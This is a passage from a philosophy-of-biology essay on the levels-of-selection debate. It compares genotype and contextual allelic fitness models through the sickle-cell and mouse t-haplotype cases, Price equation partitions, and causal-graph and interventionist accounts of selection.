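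Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call the conversion trivial, and the algebra is easy. But it adds to Sterelny and Kitcher's case, which rested mostly on single examples. The equations convert one description into the other for every case with two types and groups of a fixed size, and no information is lost in either direction.

### The sickle-cell numbers in both forms

Let A be the normal allele and B the sickle allele, so i is the number of normal alleles a person has. The genotype fitnesses of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2 are then the outputs π₂, π₁ and π₀. A heterozygote passes on its two alleles equally often, so φ₁ is one half.

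| Genotype | Output (π) | Normal allele's share (φ) | Copies per normal allele (α) | Copies per sickle allele (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal alleles | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | none present |
| One of each | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two sickle alleles | 0.2 | 0 | none present | 0.1 |

The values in the last two columns are half the contextual fitnesses in Sterelny and Kitcher's scheme, because here the two alleles split the genotype's fitness. Halving all the values doesn't change their ratios, so the predictions stay the same.

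To find the stable mixture under random mating, one compares the two alleles beside the same partner, as Sterelny and Kitcher did. The normal allele's advantage beside a sickle allele is α₁ − β₀, and the sickle allele's advantage beside a normal allele is β₁ − α₂. The mixture settles where the two advantages cancel, each weighted by how common that partner is:

q(α₁ − β₀) = p(β₁ − α₂)

Here q is the frequency of the sickle allele and p is the frequency of the normal allele. The equation becomes 0.4q = 0.05p, which gives q = 1/9, the same value the genotype model gave.

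Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call this way of comparing types *last member analysis*. It compares how many copies each type would leave if it joined a group whose other members were already in place. If A would leave more copies than B whatever the others are, A takes over the population from any starting point, provided that groups form at random. If B would always leave more, B takes over. In groups of two, there are two other possibilities. If the type that would leave more copies is always the one that differs from the other member, as in the sickle-cell case, the population keeps both types. If it is always the one that matches the other member, whichever type is common enough at the start takes over.

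A biologist can get the same answers from π and φ, but must first multiply them together. That extra step is a practical reason to use the contextual numbers for this purpose, but it has no bearing on which numbers represent causes.

### Why average fitnesses do not translate

The translation applies to contextual allelic fitness. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith warn in a note that Sober, Lewontin and others use "allelic fitness" to mean an allele's average fitness, which also depends on allele frequencies.

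The two averages also contain too little information to determine the parameters of either model. For one locus with two alleles, the contextual model has four parameters (α₁, α₂, β₀ and β₁), and so does the collective model (π₀, π₁, π₂ and φ₁), but there are only two averages at any one set of frequencies. Sober and Lewontin did recover the genotype fitnesses from the averages in a footnote, but only by setting the heterozygote's fitness at 1 and assuming equal transmission, each of which removes one unknown.

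The translation is consistent with Sober and Lewontin's 1982 argument, which showed that an allele's average fitness can hide what happens in the genotypes. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith showed that the full set of contextual fitnesses, unlike the average, keeps all the information in the genotype model.

### How groups form

Neither set of numbers can predict evolution without knowledge of how often each kind of group occurs. If fᵢ is the proportion of groups with i members of type A, the frequency of A in the next generation is

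p′ = Σ fᵢ(i/n)αᵢ / w = Σ fᵢφᵢπᵢ / π

where w is the mean fitness of a particle and π the mean output of a group. The translation equations turn the middle expression into the one on the right.

This gives the frequency of A after one round of selection. To calculate the next round, we need to know which groups the new particles form. A model is *dynamically sufficient* if its present state and fixed rules determine all its later states. For a single locus, random mating supplies the rule for forming groups, since it fixes the genotype proportions for any value of p. With such a rule, both the contextual and the collective model can run for any number of generations.

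Lewontin's case of mating between relatives showed that the rule can matter as much as the fitnesses. At the extreme, normal and sickle alleles would each pair only with their own kind, so only the values 0.45 and 0.1 would count. The sickle allele would fall from a frequency of one ninth to about 0.027 in a single generation and keep falling until it disappeared.

Both models need such a rule, so the requirement gives the genotype model no advantage. Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin (1993), in *The Dimensions of Selection*, had already examined how the variables a model needs are related to the units of selection.

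### Unequal shares in a heterozygote

The two descriptions are easier to tell apart when a heterozygote transmits its alleles unequally. Suppose, contrary to fact, that 40 per cent of a heterozygote's successful sperm and eggs carried the normal allele and 60 per cent carried the sickle allele. The three genotypes survive as before, so their outputs remain 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2, and only φ₁ changes, from 0.5 to 0.4. In the contextual model, α₁ becomes 0.4 and β₁ becomes 0.6.

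The equation for the equilibrium is now 0.3q = 0.15p, so the frequency of the sickle allele rises from one ninth to one third. One newborn in nine would have two sickle alleles, compared with one in 81 before, and the mean fitness of the population would fall from 0.911 to 0.867. If the bias were strong enough to give the sickle allele more than 90 per cent of a heterozygote's successful sperm and eggs, α₁ would be lower than β₀. The normal allele would then do worse than the sickle allele whichever allele it was paired with, and it would die out, leaving a population in which everyone had sickle-cell anaemia.

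This limits Lloyd's charge of relabelling to cases of equal transmission. A genotype's fitness is only its output π, while an allele's contextual fitness depends on both π and φ, so relabelling the heterozygote's 1.0 could not produce 0.4 and 0.6. A defender of the genotype model can answer that the collective description also includes the unequal split. The split appears in φ₁, which describes what happens between the alleles inside a heterozygote.

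Unequal transmission also makes the sickle-cell case much more like the hawk-dove game, because the sickle allele now behaves like a hawk. It does best when paired with a normal allele and worst when paired with another sickle allele, and in a heterozygote it does better than the normal allele.

Equal transmission also rules out the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two cooperators do better than two defectors, although each player would gain by defecting. If A is the cooperator, the game requires that α₁ < β₀ < α₂ < β₁, which is impossible because equal transmission makes α₁ equal to β₁. But an allele that biases transmission in its own favour and harms its carriers can be the defector.

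### The mouse t-allele and selfish DNA

The t-allele in house mice, which Waters redescribed at the level of the gene, is a real allele that biases transmission. It is a long block of chromosome 17. Several reversed stretches prevent it from recombining with the ordinary version, so mice inherit it whole, and geneticists call it the *t-haplotype*.

*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports laboratory crosses in which males with one t-haplotype passed it to 89.7 per cent of their 175 offspring by females with none. When only the mother carried it, 51.8 per cent of 203 offspring inherited it, which is consistent with equal transmission. The female's genotype also seemed to affect the male's bias. When both parents carried the t-haplotype, 78.6 per cent of the surviving offspring had it, rather than the expected 90.7 per cent. A single value of φ₁ is therefore too simple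 even for heterozygous males, because their bias may depend on the mate.

A male heterozygous for the t-haplotype makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, the t-haplotype works through a poison-antidote system that impairs the tails of sperm lacking the haplotype. Biologists still call this meiotic drive, although the bias comes from how well the sperm swim rather than how many of each kind there are. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's φ covers both sources of bias because it counts the copies that reach the next generation.

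Some versions of the t-haplotype kill mice that inherit two copies, and others make the males sterile. For a lethal version, one can calculate how common carriers should be if mating is random, the population is large, and nothing else affects survival or breeding. If a heterozygous male passes it to a fraction m of his offspring, the proportion of carriers among adults settles at

H = 1 − √[(1 − m)/m]

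With m = 0.897, about 66 per cent of adult mice should be carriers. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, put the actual share at between 0 and about 30 per cent, depending on the population. Something else must be keeping the t-haplotype below its predicted frequency. Lewontin and Dunn proposed the extinction of small breeding groups, and other biologists have looked at females that mate with several males. Changing from genotype fitnesses to allele fitnesses could not have revealed either factor, because both models would have made the same wrong prediction.

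Meiotic drive is one way that *selfish DNA*, which spreads without benefiting the organism, becomes more common. Presgraves and colleagues describe other examples. In maize, female heterozygotes pass an abnormal form of chromosome 10 to roughly 70 to 83 per cent of their offspring. In the fungus *Podospora*, certain genes produce a toxin that reaches all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores carrying the gene, so the other spores die.

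*Transposable elements* increase in another way, by inserting extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. They are the largest component of many genomes, including those of many plants and animals. About 45 years ago, biologists still disputed the idea that so much DNA existed because it was good at getting copied. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equations would need some adjustment to cover transposable elements, because a genome that keeps gaining copies is not a group of fixed size.

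Presgraves and colleagues think drive is more common than the known cases suggest. Researchers have found it most easily where it distorts the sex ratio or affects a visible trait. Once a driving allele has replaced all its rivals, no heterozygotes remain in which to observe a bias.

### A process and a perspective

Presgraves and colleagues write that selfish genetic elements "legitimize" a gene's-eye view of evolution. Whether they do depends on what that view is taken to mean. Okasha points out that "genic selection" is ambiguous, and he distinguishes a process from a perspective. The process, genic selection, takes place inside an organism when some of its genes gain at the expense of others. The perspective, the gene's-eye view, is a way of thinking about any case of selection, including cases where all the competition is between organisms.

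In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's terms, genic selection as a process occurs at a locus when φ₁ differs from one half, while adopting the genic perspective means choosing to write a model with α and β. The mouse t-haplotype is excellent evidence that the process occurs, but not that it occurs at the sickle-cell locus, where transmission is equal. The perspective needs no support from mice, since the algebra guarantees that it is available for the sickle allele as well. Someone who argues from the t-haplotype that all selection is genic has therefore switched from the first meaning of "genic selection" to the second.

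The distinction also helps with the conflict that Okasha found between Sober's two arguments against averaging. Genotypes with fitnesses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and equal transmission can pass Sober and Lewontin's test for genic selection. They fail Sober and Wilson's test, because the alleles within each heterozygote do equally well and all the differences in fitness are between organisms. The two verdicts are compatible if Sober and Lewontin were asking whether the allele makes a consistent difference to fitness and Sober and Wilson were asking whether selection takes place inside organisms.

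### Sober and Wilson on the averaging fallacy

Sober and Wilson made their argument in *Unto Others* (1998), a defence of group selection. The biologist Robert Trivers attacked the book in *Review of Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's "Unto Others"*, which also contains their reply. In the reply, they accuse him of the *averaging fallacy*, which is to average a trait's effects over all groups and then call the trait self-interested because its average is high, even if it spread only because some groups did better than others. By that standard every trait that evolves is self-interested, and group selection is impossible by definition.

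They considered the selfish gene the best example. A gene can spread by harming the other genes in its body, as in meiotic drive, or by helping its body do better than others. Calling the gene selfish in both cases hides the difference between a gene that disrupts an organism and one that contributes to it.

Trivers replied that in his own work he had used "selfish genes" only for genes that benefit themselves at a cost to most of the others in the same individual. This is the process Okasha describes, so the accusation does not apply to Trivers on this point. He also objected that dividing selection into components does not show that the between-group component is strong, and that biologists have to measure its strength, preferably under well-defined conditions. This is a fair demand, but it concerns how important group selection is in nature. Sober and Wilson could accept it and still object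 to a definition that hides the between-group component.

The two sides also disagreed about why bodies are so well integrated. Trivers had estimated that drive can involve selection coefficients of 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent or less for selection between individuals. Sober and Wilson asked how individual selection could prevail against drive that strong. Trivers answered that driving alleles are usually rare, and that nearly all the other genes in the body benefit from suppressing them. He doubted that animal groups offer a close parallel, because an animal can leave its group but a gene stays with the same other genes until reproduction. His answer suggests that the fixed membership of a genotype, which a contextual model treats as a feature of the environment, strongly affects the outcome of selection among genes.

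Kerr and Godfrey-Smith imagine a tandem bicycle contest to show what averaging can hide. Two riders share a 20-dollar prize if they finish in time. Special shoes cost a dollar a pair. The team is certain to lose if neither rider buys them, has an even chance of winning if one does, and is certain to win if both do.

| Partner | Rider who buys shoes | Rider who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Has no special shoes | $4 | $0 |
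| Has special shoes | $9 | $5 |

If only one of two riders sharing a bicycle buys special shoes, the buyer ends up with a dollar less than the other rider. But a rider gains four dollars by buying the shoes, whether or not the partner buys them too. If the payoffs are fitnesses and pairs form at random, buyers take over the population.

On Sober and Wilson's definition, buying the shoes is altruistic. It puts the buyer at a disadvantage within a mixed team but raises the team's total earnings, which are $0 with no buyers, $9 with one and $18 with two. The trait spreads because teams with more buyers earn more. An individualist would say there is no altruism to explain, because the shoes earn their wearer $5 and cost $1.

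If half the riders buy shoes, buyers average $6.50 and the others $2.50. Someone who knew only these averages would not realize that a buyer always does worse than a partner who buys nothing. A model that keeps only averages can therefore be fairly accused of hiding the facts. The accusation does not apply to the contextual model, which records the four dollars and the five dollars separately and lets anyone calculate the team totals. A believer in group selection can also use the individual payoffs.

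The remaining disagreement is about causes. As Kerr and Godfrey-Smith understand them, Sober and Wilson accept that a model with fitnesses only for individuals can make correct predictions about altruism, but deny that it represents the causal structure correctly. The translation equations cannot refute that denial, because they only relate the numbers in one model to those in the other. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith explicitly decline to assess whether group selection is a causal force, and ask only how models that assign fitnesses to groups relate to models that do not.

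### Switching between the two views

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith call their position "gestalt-switching pluralism", after the sudden switch people experience with the Necker cube. They think biologists should stop arguing over which perspective is better in general. Several earlier pluralists largely agreed, and advised choosing whichever perspective suits the case. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith go further and recommend using both on a single case, because each makes some facts obvious and obscures others.

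Their most elaborate example is a parasitic fluke that passes through a snail and then an ant before it reaches a cow or a sheep. In the ant, one fluke may form a cyst in the brain, which makes the ant climb to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it. The fluke in the brain dies, but its companions benefit. Suppose that only some flukes are altruists, which will take this role. In a simplified version, a snail picks up three flukes at random, each fluke doubles, and one ant swallows all six. If at least one of the six is an altruist, every fluke except the one in the brain reaches a grazing animal; otherwise, each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so.

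One can model this with the six flukes in the ant as the group. A fluke does better by being selfish whatever the other five are, so selfish flukes would win if groups formed at random. But groups do not form at random, because every fluke has doubled and a rare altruist is always with its twin. One of the two dies in the brain and the other survives, so each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 10 per cent for flukes in ants without altruists. Altruists therefore spread when rare.

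Another option is to treat the three flukes in the snail as the group and count how many of each fluke's offspring reach a grazing animal. These groups do form at random. A lone altruist has two offspring, one of which survives. A fluke in a group without altruists has only 0.2 surviving offspring on average, so altruists again spread when rare. In both models, selfish flukes do better once altruists are common, and the population ends up with a mixture of the two.

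The doubling in the snail changes which groups form in the ant model, but it changes the fitnesses in the snail model. Learning both methods is worthwhile because one helps us understand how relatives come to be together and the other why having a twin is an advantage. This claim about understanding is more modest than Waters's claim that both descriptions are causally correct. A critic could use both models regularly and still believe that only one identifies the causes.

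### Populations without groups

The choice between two descriptions is not always available. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, considers animals spread over a grid, where each affects the fitness of its four nearest neighbours. An animal may have no effect on its neighbours' other neighbours, so the interactions do not divide the population into separate groups. If one links all the animals connected by a chain of neighbours, the whole population becomes a single group with no other group to compete against.

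If each animal is instead put at the centre of its own group of five, every animal belongs to five groups, and its offspring count towards the success of all of them. Most of the neighbours that affect an outer member's success are also outside the group. Godfrey-Smith concludes that it is a mistake to describe such a population as having selection between and within groups. A model that gives fitnesses to individuals and counts their neighbours as environment still works. It can even explain altruism, which may spread if altruists tend to have altruists as neighbours.

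The contextual description can therefore be given in more cases than the collective one, which agrees with Sterelny and Kitcher's claim that the lower-level view is more general. But Godfrey-Smith requires only that a population divide, at least approximately, into groups with a real biological basis. Alleles at a single locus easily meet this requirement, because each belongs to one organism and is paired with one other allele. The difficulty with the grid is no reason to drop genotypes from the explanation of sickle-cell anaemia.

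## Whether models that make the same predictions can disagree about causes

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equations convert genotype fitnesses into contextual allelic fitnesses and back without losing information, so we cannot choose between the two sets of numbers by counting genes or organisms. But in 2006 Brandon and Nijhout claimed to have found cases in which gene-level and genotype-level models make different predictions and the gene-level predictions are wrong. If they were right, observation could settle the dispute without any theory of causation.

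### Small populations near equilibrium

Brandon and Nijhout's argument in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection* concerns populations small enough for chance to matter. *Genetic drift* is random change in allele frequencies that occurs because only a finite number of organisms breed. In their main example, the heterozygote has a fitness of 1 and both homozygotes have a fitness of 1 − s, with s = 0.5. Selection then holds both alleles at a frequency of one half. They exclude Sober and Lewontin's lethal version, where s = 1, because they think drift is impossible if some genotypes are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die.

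Geneticists compare selection with drift by calculating 4Ns, where N is roughly the number of breeding organisms. Brandon and Nijhout count selection as dominant if 4Ns is at least 10 and drift as dominant if it is at most 0.1. With 100 organisms and s = 0.5, it is 200, so selection easily dominates. For the gene-level model they replace s with s*, the proportion by which A's average fitness falls short of a's:

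s* = s(2p − 1) / (1 + ps − s).

When p is one half, s* is zero, so 4Ns* is also zero however large the population is. Brandon and Nijhout conclude that a genic selectionist must expect drift to dominate at equilibrium, even though selection is keeping the frequencies stable there.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* that they had applied the thresholds for one quantity to a different one. "Selection dominates" is a label for a range of predictions and adds no prediction of its own. Someone who defines "much faster" as at least one kilometre per hour faster must change the number to 0.62 when switching to miles. Because s* depends on p, its thresholds must depend on p too. Converted properly, the condition for selection to dominate, when p is above one half, is

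s* ≥ (2p − 1) / (0.4N + p − 1).

Suppose 101 of the 200 alleles in the population are A. Then s* is about 0.0066 and 4Ns* is about 2.7, so Brandon and Nijhout would say that neither process dominates. But the converted threshold is about 0.00025, and by that standard selection dominates by a wide margin, as in the genotype model. When exactly half the alleles are A, the converted thresholds are both zero and do not classify the case. Weinberger regards this as missing information, which critics of genic selection had pointed out long before, rather than as a false prediction.

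One can also check the predictions without using these labels. In the standard model of drift, the next generation's 200 alleles are a random sample from the pool that remains after selection. If the frequency of A is exactly one half, the pool is half A with or without selection, so the next step depends on chance alone. Suppose that A drifts to 0.55. Its average fitness is now 0.725, compared with 0.775 for a, so its expected frequency in the next generation is 0.533. Selection has removed a third of the deviation. After fifty generations, such populations will typically be about 0.05 from one half, compared with about 0.24 under drift alone. A gene-level model predicts this correctly as long as the modeller recalculates the averages each generation, rather than leaving s* at zero after the frequency has changed.

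Brandon and Nijhout use average allelic fitness, as does Weinberger, so their exchange does not test Sterelny and Kitcher's version of genic selection, which uses contextual fitnesses. Contextual fitnesses do not become equal at equilibrium. Beside A, allele a has a fitness of 1 and A has 0.5. Beside a, allele A has a fitness of 1 and a has 0.5. The difference is s at every frequency, so the original thresholds apply without conversion. Even a sound argument about s* would therefore have refuted only a gene-level model built from averages, although Brandon and Nijhout claim in their subtitle to refute pluralistic genic selectionism as well.

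Weinberger still thinks the gene-level model leaves out too much. Two populations can have the same pattern of average allelic fitnesses even if one has a constant heterozygote advantage and the other has genotype fitnesses that change with frequency. Distinguishing these cases takes information that the averages omit and contextual fitnesses include. The models' agreement also depends on random mating, which allows genotype frequencies to be calculated from allele frequencies. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008) point out in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation* that most models of sexual populations have to convert back and forth between the two, usually by relying on unstated assumptions.

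### Two ways to divide one change

If the models agree about what will happen, they might still differ over how much of the change is due to each level. Biologists often approach this question with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let z be the value of a trait in an organism and w the organism's fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

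Cov(w, z) is the *covariance* of fitness and the trait, which is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive if organisms with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. E(wΔz) is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness, and it is zero if offspring match their parents exactly. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, derives the equation from the definitions of these averages, so it holds whatever makes the organisms live or die.

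If the population consists of groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within each group,

where W and Z are a group's average fitness and average trait value. Biologists usually interpret Cov(W, Z) as the effect of selection between groups and the rest as the effect of selection within them.

In a hypothetical population, eight female deer live in two herds of four. A fast deer (z = 1) has three daughters and a slow one (z = 0) has one, whichever herd she lives in, and daughters are as fast as their mothers. One herd has three fast deer and the other has one. The proportion of fast deer rises from one half to three quarters in the next generation, a change of 0.25. The average number of daughters is two, so the relative fitness of a fast deer is 1.5 and that of a slow deer is 0.5. The herds' average relative fitnesses (W) are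 therefore 1.25 and 0.75, and their proportions of fast deer (Z) are 0.75 and 0.25, so Cov(W, Z) is 0.0625. On the usual interpretation, selection between herds produced a quarter of the change, although no deer's number of daughters depended on which herd she lived in.

The figure also depends on how the same eight deer happen to be distributed:

| Fast deer in the two herds | Within-herd part | Between-herd part | Total change |
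|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Contextual analysis*, a method popular with researchers who study real populations, avoids this mistake. It uses regression to estimate an organism's fitness from its own trait and its group's average at the same time:

w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + error.

The total change is then β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z), where Var, the variance, measures how widely values are spread. In the example where one herd has three fast deer and the other has one, w = 0.5 + z fits every animal exactly, so β₂ is zero and the whole change of 0.25 belongs to the individual level. If one herd is entirely fast and the other entirely slow, β₁ and β₂ can't be determined separately, because every deer's speed equals her herd's average.

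Contextual analysis also makes mistakes. Krupp describes two that Okasha found by treating alleles as the individuals and organisms as the groups. In one case, all organisms pass on the same number of alleles, but A ends up in more than half of a heterozygote's sperm and eggs. Contextual analysis finds an organism-level effect even though organisms don't differ in fitness. In the other case, AA organisms pass on 16 copies, AB organisms 12 and BB organisms 8. Organisms now differ in fitness, but contextual analysis finds no organism-level effect because each A leaves 8 copies and each B leaves 4, regardless of the allele it is paired with.

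The table gives the results for both methods, assuming in the two genetic cases that the alleles are equally common and that mating is random. In the case with equal organisms, 80 per cent of a heterozygote's sperm and eggs carry A.

| Case | Price, lower level | Price, higher level | Contextual, lower level | Contextual, higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herds with 3 and 1 fast deer | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
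| Biased transmission, equal organisms | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Organisms leaving 16, 12 and 8 copies | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0 |

The two methods in the table give the same total in every row, but each divides that total misleadingly in at least one row. Okasha (2004), in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, compared three such methods and found none wholly satisfactory. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, both methods in the table give zero for both levels, because they divide up a change and at equilibrium there is none. Average allelic fitness has the same limitation.

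### Okasha's case against conventionalism

*Conventionalists* about levels of selection think that if several descriptions give the same total, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. In a 1998 passage that Krupp quotes, the biologist Steven Frank wrote that the choice between partitions is "partly a matter of taste".

In his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha uses cases like the deer to argue against conventionalism. He calls the herds' apparent contribution a *cross-level by-product*, an association at one level that results from selection at another. The herd with more fast deer does better only because more of its members do better individually.

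Now suppose that speed does nothing for the deer that has it, but wolves avoid herds with many fast deer. Every deer has 2.5 daughters in the faster herd and 1.5 in the slower herd. The between-herd part of the Price equation is again 0.0625. To find out which situation is real, a biologist could swap a slow deer from one herd with a slow deer from the other, which leaves the makeup of both herds unchanged. If only a deer's own speed matters, both slow deer will still have one daughter each. If wolves avoid the faster herd, the deer that joins it can expect 2.5 daughters instead of 1.5.

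The two situations differ in their causes, whichever equation we choose. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka connect this point to Williams's distinction between a group adaptation and a "fortuitous group benefit". A trait is a group adaptation if it evolved because it helped groups. A herd may instead be fast only because fast individuals do well. Calling every non-zero Cov(W, Z) group selection would erase that distinction.

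Biologists have had a similar argument about help between relatives, which they can model as kin selection or as group selection. *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* (2019) suggests that the two models may be equivalent only as statistical formalisms, and that this equivalence may imply nothing about causes. W. D. Hamilton, who first derived such an equivalence, recognized that it obscured some important biological distinctions.

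The deer example is a good argument against inferring from equal totals that there is nothing left to discover. It is a weaker argument against Waters or Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, because a model that gives each deer a fitness for each kind of herd will include any effect the wolves have. These pluralists can accept the result of the experiment and still describe it in two ways.

In a 2011 commentary, Sober agreed with the criticism of conventionalism in Okasha's book. He argued that conventionalists had overlooked what realists mean by genic selection, which is variation in fitness among the genes within one organism. Okasha separates this process from the gene's-eye view. Genic selection in this sense includes meiotic drive but not the spread of the sickle allele.

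Sober's definition makes the existence of genic selection a matter of fact, which is an advantage over definitions that make all selection genic automatically. But Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters can agree with him about every fact it covers. They said that the sickle allele's properties cause its copies to increase, not that the allele outcompetes its partner inside the body, and a definition of "genic selection" cannot refute that causal claim.

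### Changing one variable at a time

Waters used Woodward's interventionist theory of causation to defend the view that alleles are causes. The theory's test is to change one variable while holding the others fixed, and its results differ among the three kinds of fitness.

Genotype fitness passes this test easily, because we can change one genotype's chance of survival, leave the other two alone, and predict where the population will settle. Suppose a treatment for anaemia raises the fitness of people with two sickle alleles from 0.2 to 0.6 and affects nobody else. The equilibrium frequency of the sickle allele then rises from one ninth to one fifth.

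Average allelic fitness does much worse. Nobody can change it while holding fixed the genotype fitnesses and how often each allele has each partner, because it is calculated from them. One has to change something else, and the long-term result depends on what that is. Suppose half the alleles are sickle alleles, so their average fitness is 0.6 and that of the normal alleles is 0.95. Here are two ways to raise the sickle allele's average to 0.7 without changing the normal allele's:

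| Change | Two normal alleles | One of each | Two sickle alleles | Sickle frequency after one generation | Sickle frequency at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat anaemia | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.424 | 0.143 |
| Make the heterozygote's advantage larger | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.424 | 0.333 |

No matter how someone alters the averages, they determine the allele frequencies one generation later, but the populations diverge after that. Total cholesterol is a similar variable. It is the sum of several components with different effects on the heart, so a doctor who knows only that a drug will raise the total cannot predict how the drug will affect a patient.

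An allele's contextual fitness, meaning its fitness when paired with a given partner allele, can be interpreted causally for a particular egg, because swapping one allele beside that partner has the same effect however common either allele is in the rest of the population. But when a heterozygote transmits its two alleles equally, their contextual fitnesses are equal, so an experimenter could raise one without the other only by biasing transmission.

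We cannot use the test to choose between contextual allelic fitness and genotype fitness. It requires varying one factor while holding the other constant, which makes sense for malaria and haemoglobin because they are separate things. But a genotype consists of its two alleles, so nobody can change one of the alleles without changing the genotype, or the reverse. The test therefore supports Sober and Lewontin's suspicion of averages but not their preference for genotypes.

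Interventions can also show that two factors are both causes without showing how much of the effect is due to each. Okasha and Otsuka demonstrate this for the two terms of the Price equation. Suppose, for example, that allele A enters 80 per cent of a heterozygote's sperm and eggs, but having two copies halves an organism's fitness. If the alleles start out equally common, A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one generation. Without the biased transmission it would have fallen to about 0.429, so the bias raised the result by 0.171. Without the fitness differences between organisms it would have risen to 0.65, so those differences lowered the result by 0.05. Together these effects add up to an increase of 0.121, but the actual increase was 0.1. The two causes interact because the bias operates only in heterozygotes, which are fitter than average here.

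### Causal graphs

Several philosophers and biologists have tried to identify the level of selection by drawing a *causal graph* before choosing their statistics. An arrow from one variable to another in the graph means that changing the first would directly change the second. Krupp follows Okasha's 2016 proposal that selection acts at the level whose fitness the trait directly affects.

In the sickle-cell case, a person's two alleles affect the haemoglobin they produce, which affects the person's resistance to malaria and risk of anaemia. These affect the person's survival, and therefore how many copies each allele leaves. Because the alleles affect their own success only through the body's survival, this is selection on organisms. In mice, the t-haplotype produces a poison that acts on sperm lacking the haplotype, and this effect on its success does not depend on the mouse's survival. The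 haplotype also affects its success through the organism, because mice with two copies are sterile or die. By Okasha's rule, the mouse case involves selection at the level of both the gene and the organism.

Krupp uses Dawkins's word "vehicle" for a unit that ties its members' fates together in at least one way. The members of a ship's crew may fare differently on board, but they all depend on the ship returning to harbour. A vehicle doesn't have to be alive. In one experiment, researchers chose hens for breeding by the total number of eggs laid in their cage, which made the cage a vehicle for the hens in it. A herd that doesn't affect the survival of any of its deer is not a vehicle, and its average speed is only a number calculated from the speeds of the individual deer.

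The graph also explains the errors of contextual analysis. Under biased transmission, an allele's partner directly changes how many copies the allele leaves, and it also contributes to the pair's average. The regression therefore attributes the partner's effect to the organism, even though organisms do not differ in fitness.

This approach also places the sickle-cell case at the level of the organism, but for a different reason from Sober and Lewontin's. They relied on the fact that the allele helps when paired with one partner and harms when paired with another. Krupp points out that payoffs can depend on a partner in this way without any change to the causal arrows. Two alleles that compete inside a heterozygote may each do better or worse depending on the other and still be under selection at the level of the gene. The level of selection depends on whether the alleles share the fate of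 the body that carries them. By the same rule, an allele that always helps its carriers is under selection at the level of the organism, although Sober and Lewontin's uniform-effect requirement would count it as genically selected.

Krupp concludes that the gene's-eye view and multilevel selection are frameworks for different causal processes, rather than competitors or two ways of looking at one thing. The sickle-cell diagram alone does not establish this, because a pluralist can accept every arrow in it and point out that the alleles come first and cause everything that follows. Krupp agrees that genes are among the causes, but the conclusion also requires the premise that selection acts where a trait affects fitness, and not earlier in the chain.

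Krupp's reason for distinguishing the two processes is that adaptations serve the unit whose fitness they directly affect. An allele that can spread only by helping its carrier survive will tend to produce traits that look designed for the carrier's benefit, while one that spreads by disabling rival sperm need not. This reason is substantial, and a biologist who ignored it would fail to explain why bodies are mostly well built. But it does not make contextual allelic fitness a fiction, because that measure also separates the two cases. It gives a heterozygote's alleles equal fitnesses when they affect only the carrier's survival, and unequal fitnesses when one disables sperm carrying the other.

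The graphs are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Okasha and Otsuka compare dividing up evolutionary change to asking where the money in a purse came from, which is harder than sorting it into coins and notes because the contents don't show their source. In their example, a gene increases fertility and also makes its carriers move to a place with high radiation, where mutation is more common. The terms of the Price equation still add up to the total change, but they no longer correspond to separate causes. Biologists have to do experiments or draw on what they know of the organism to find out whether an arrow belongs in the graph.

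Anderson argues in *Limits of Causal Modeling* that the standard tools can create problems when philosophers apply them to several levels at once. Anderson calls for new kinds of diagram and a revised account of *d-separation*, the rule for telling from a graph which variables should be statistically independent. The difficulty with alleles and genotypes suggests why these might be needed, since arrows normally connect things that an experimenter could change separately, and a whole is not separate from its parts. Krupp marks averages with double lines to show that they follow by definition from other variables. This prevents some mistakes but leaves open how to represent a real whole, such as a body, alongside its parts.

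### Fitness as a summary of births and deaths

All these arguments assume that fitness at some level can be a cause. In 2002, the philosophers Mohan Matthen and André Ariew rejected that assumption. They distinguished fitness in the everyday sense, how well an organism's traits equip it to survive and breed, from fitness in population genetics, a statistical measure of how fast a type can be expected to increase. Organisms survive, breed and die because of their traits and surroundings. On their view, natural selection is the overall trend that these births and deaths add up to, and it does not push the population in any direction. They compared it to the statistical trends of thermodynamics rather than to a Newtonian force.

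Philosophers call this position *statisticalism*. It treats every fitness in the equations as bookkeeping, not only the average fitness of an allele. On this view, the sickle-cell genotypes' fitnesses of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2 are also summaries, since they describe what tends to happen to many people who die in many ways. Sober and Lewontin would then be right that the allele's average fitness is not a cause, but wrong to treat the genotype's fitness as one.

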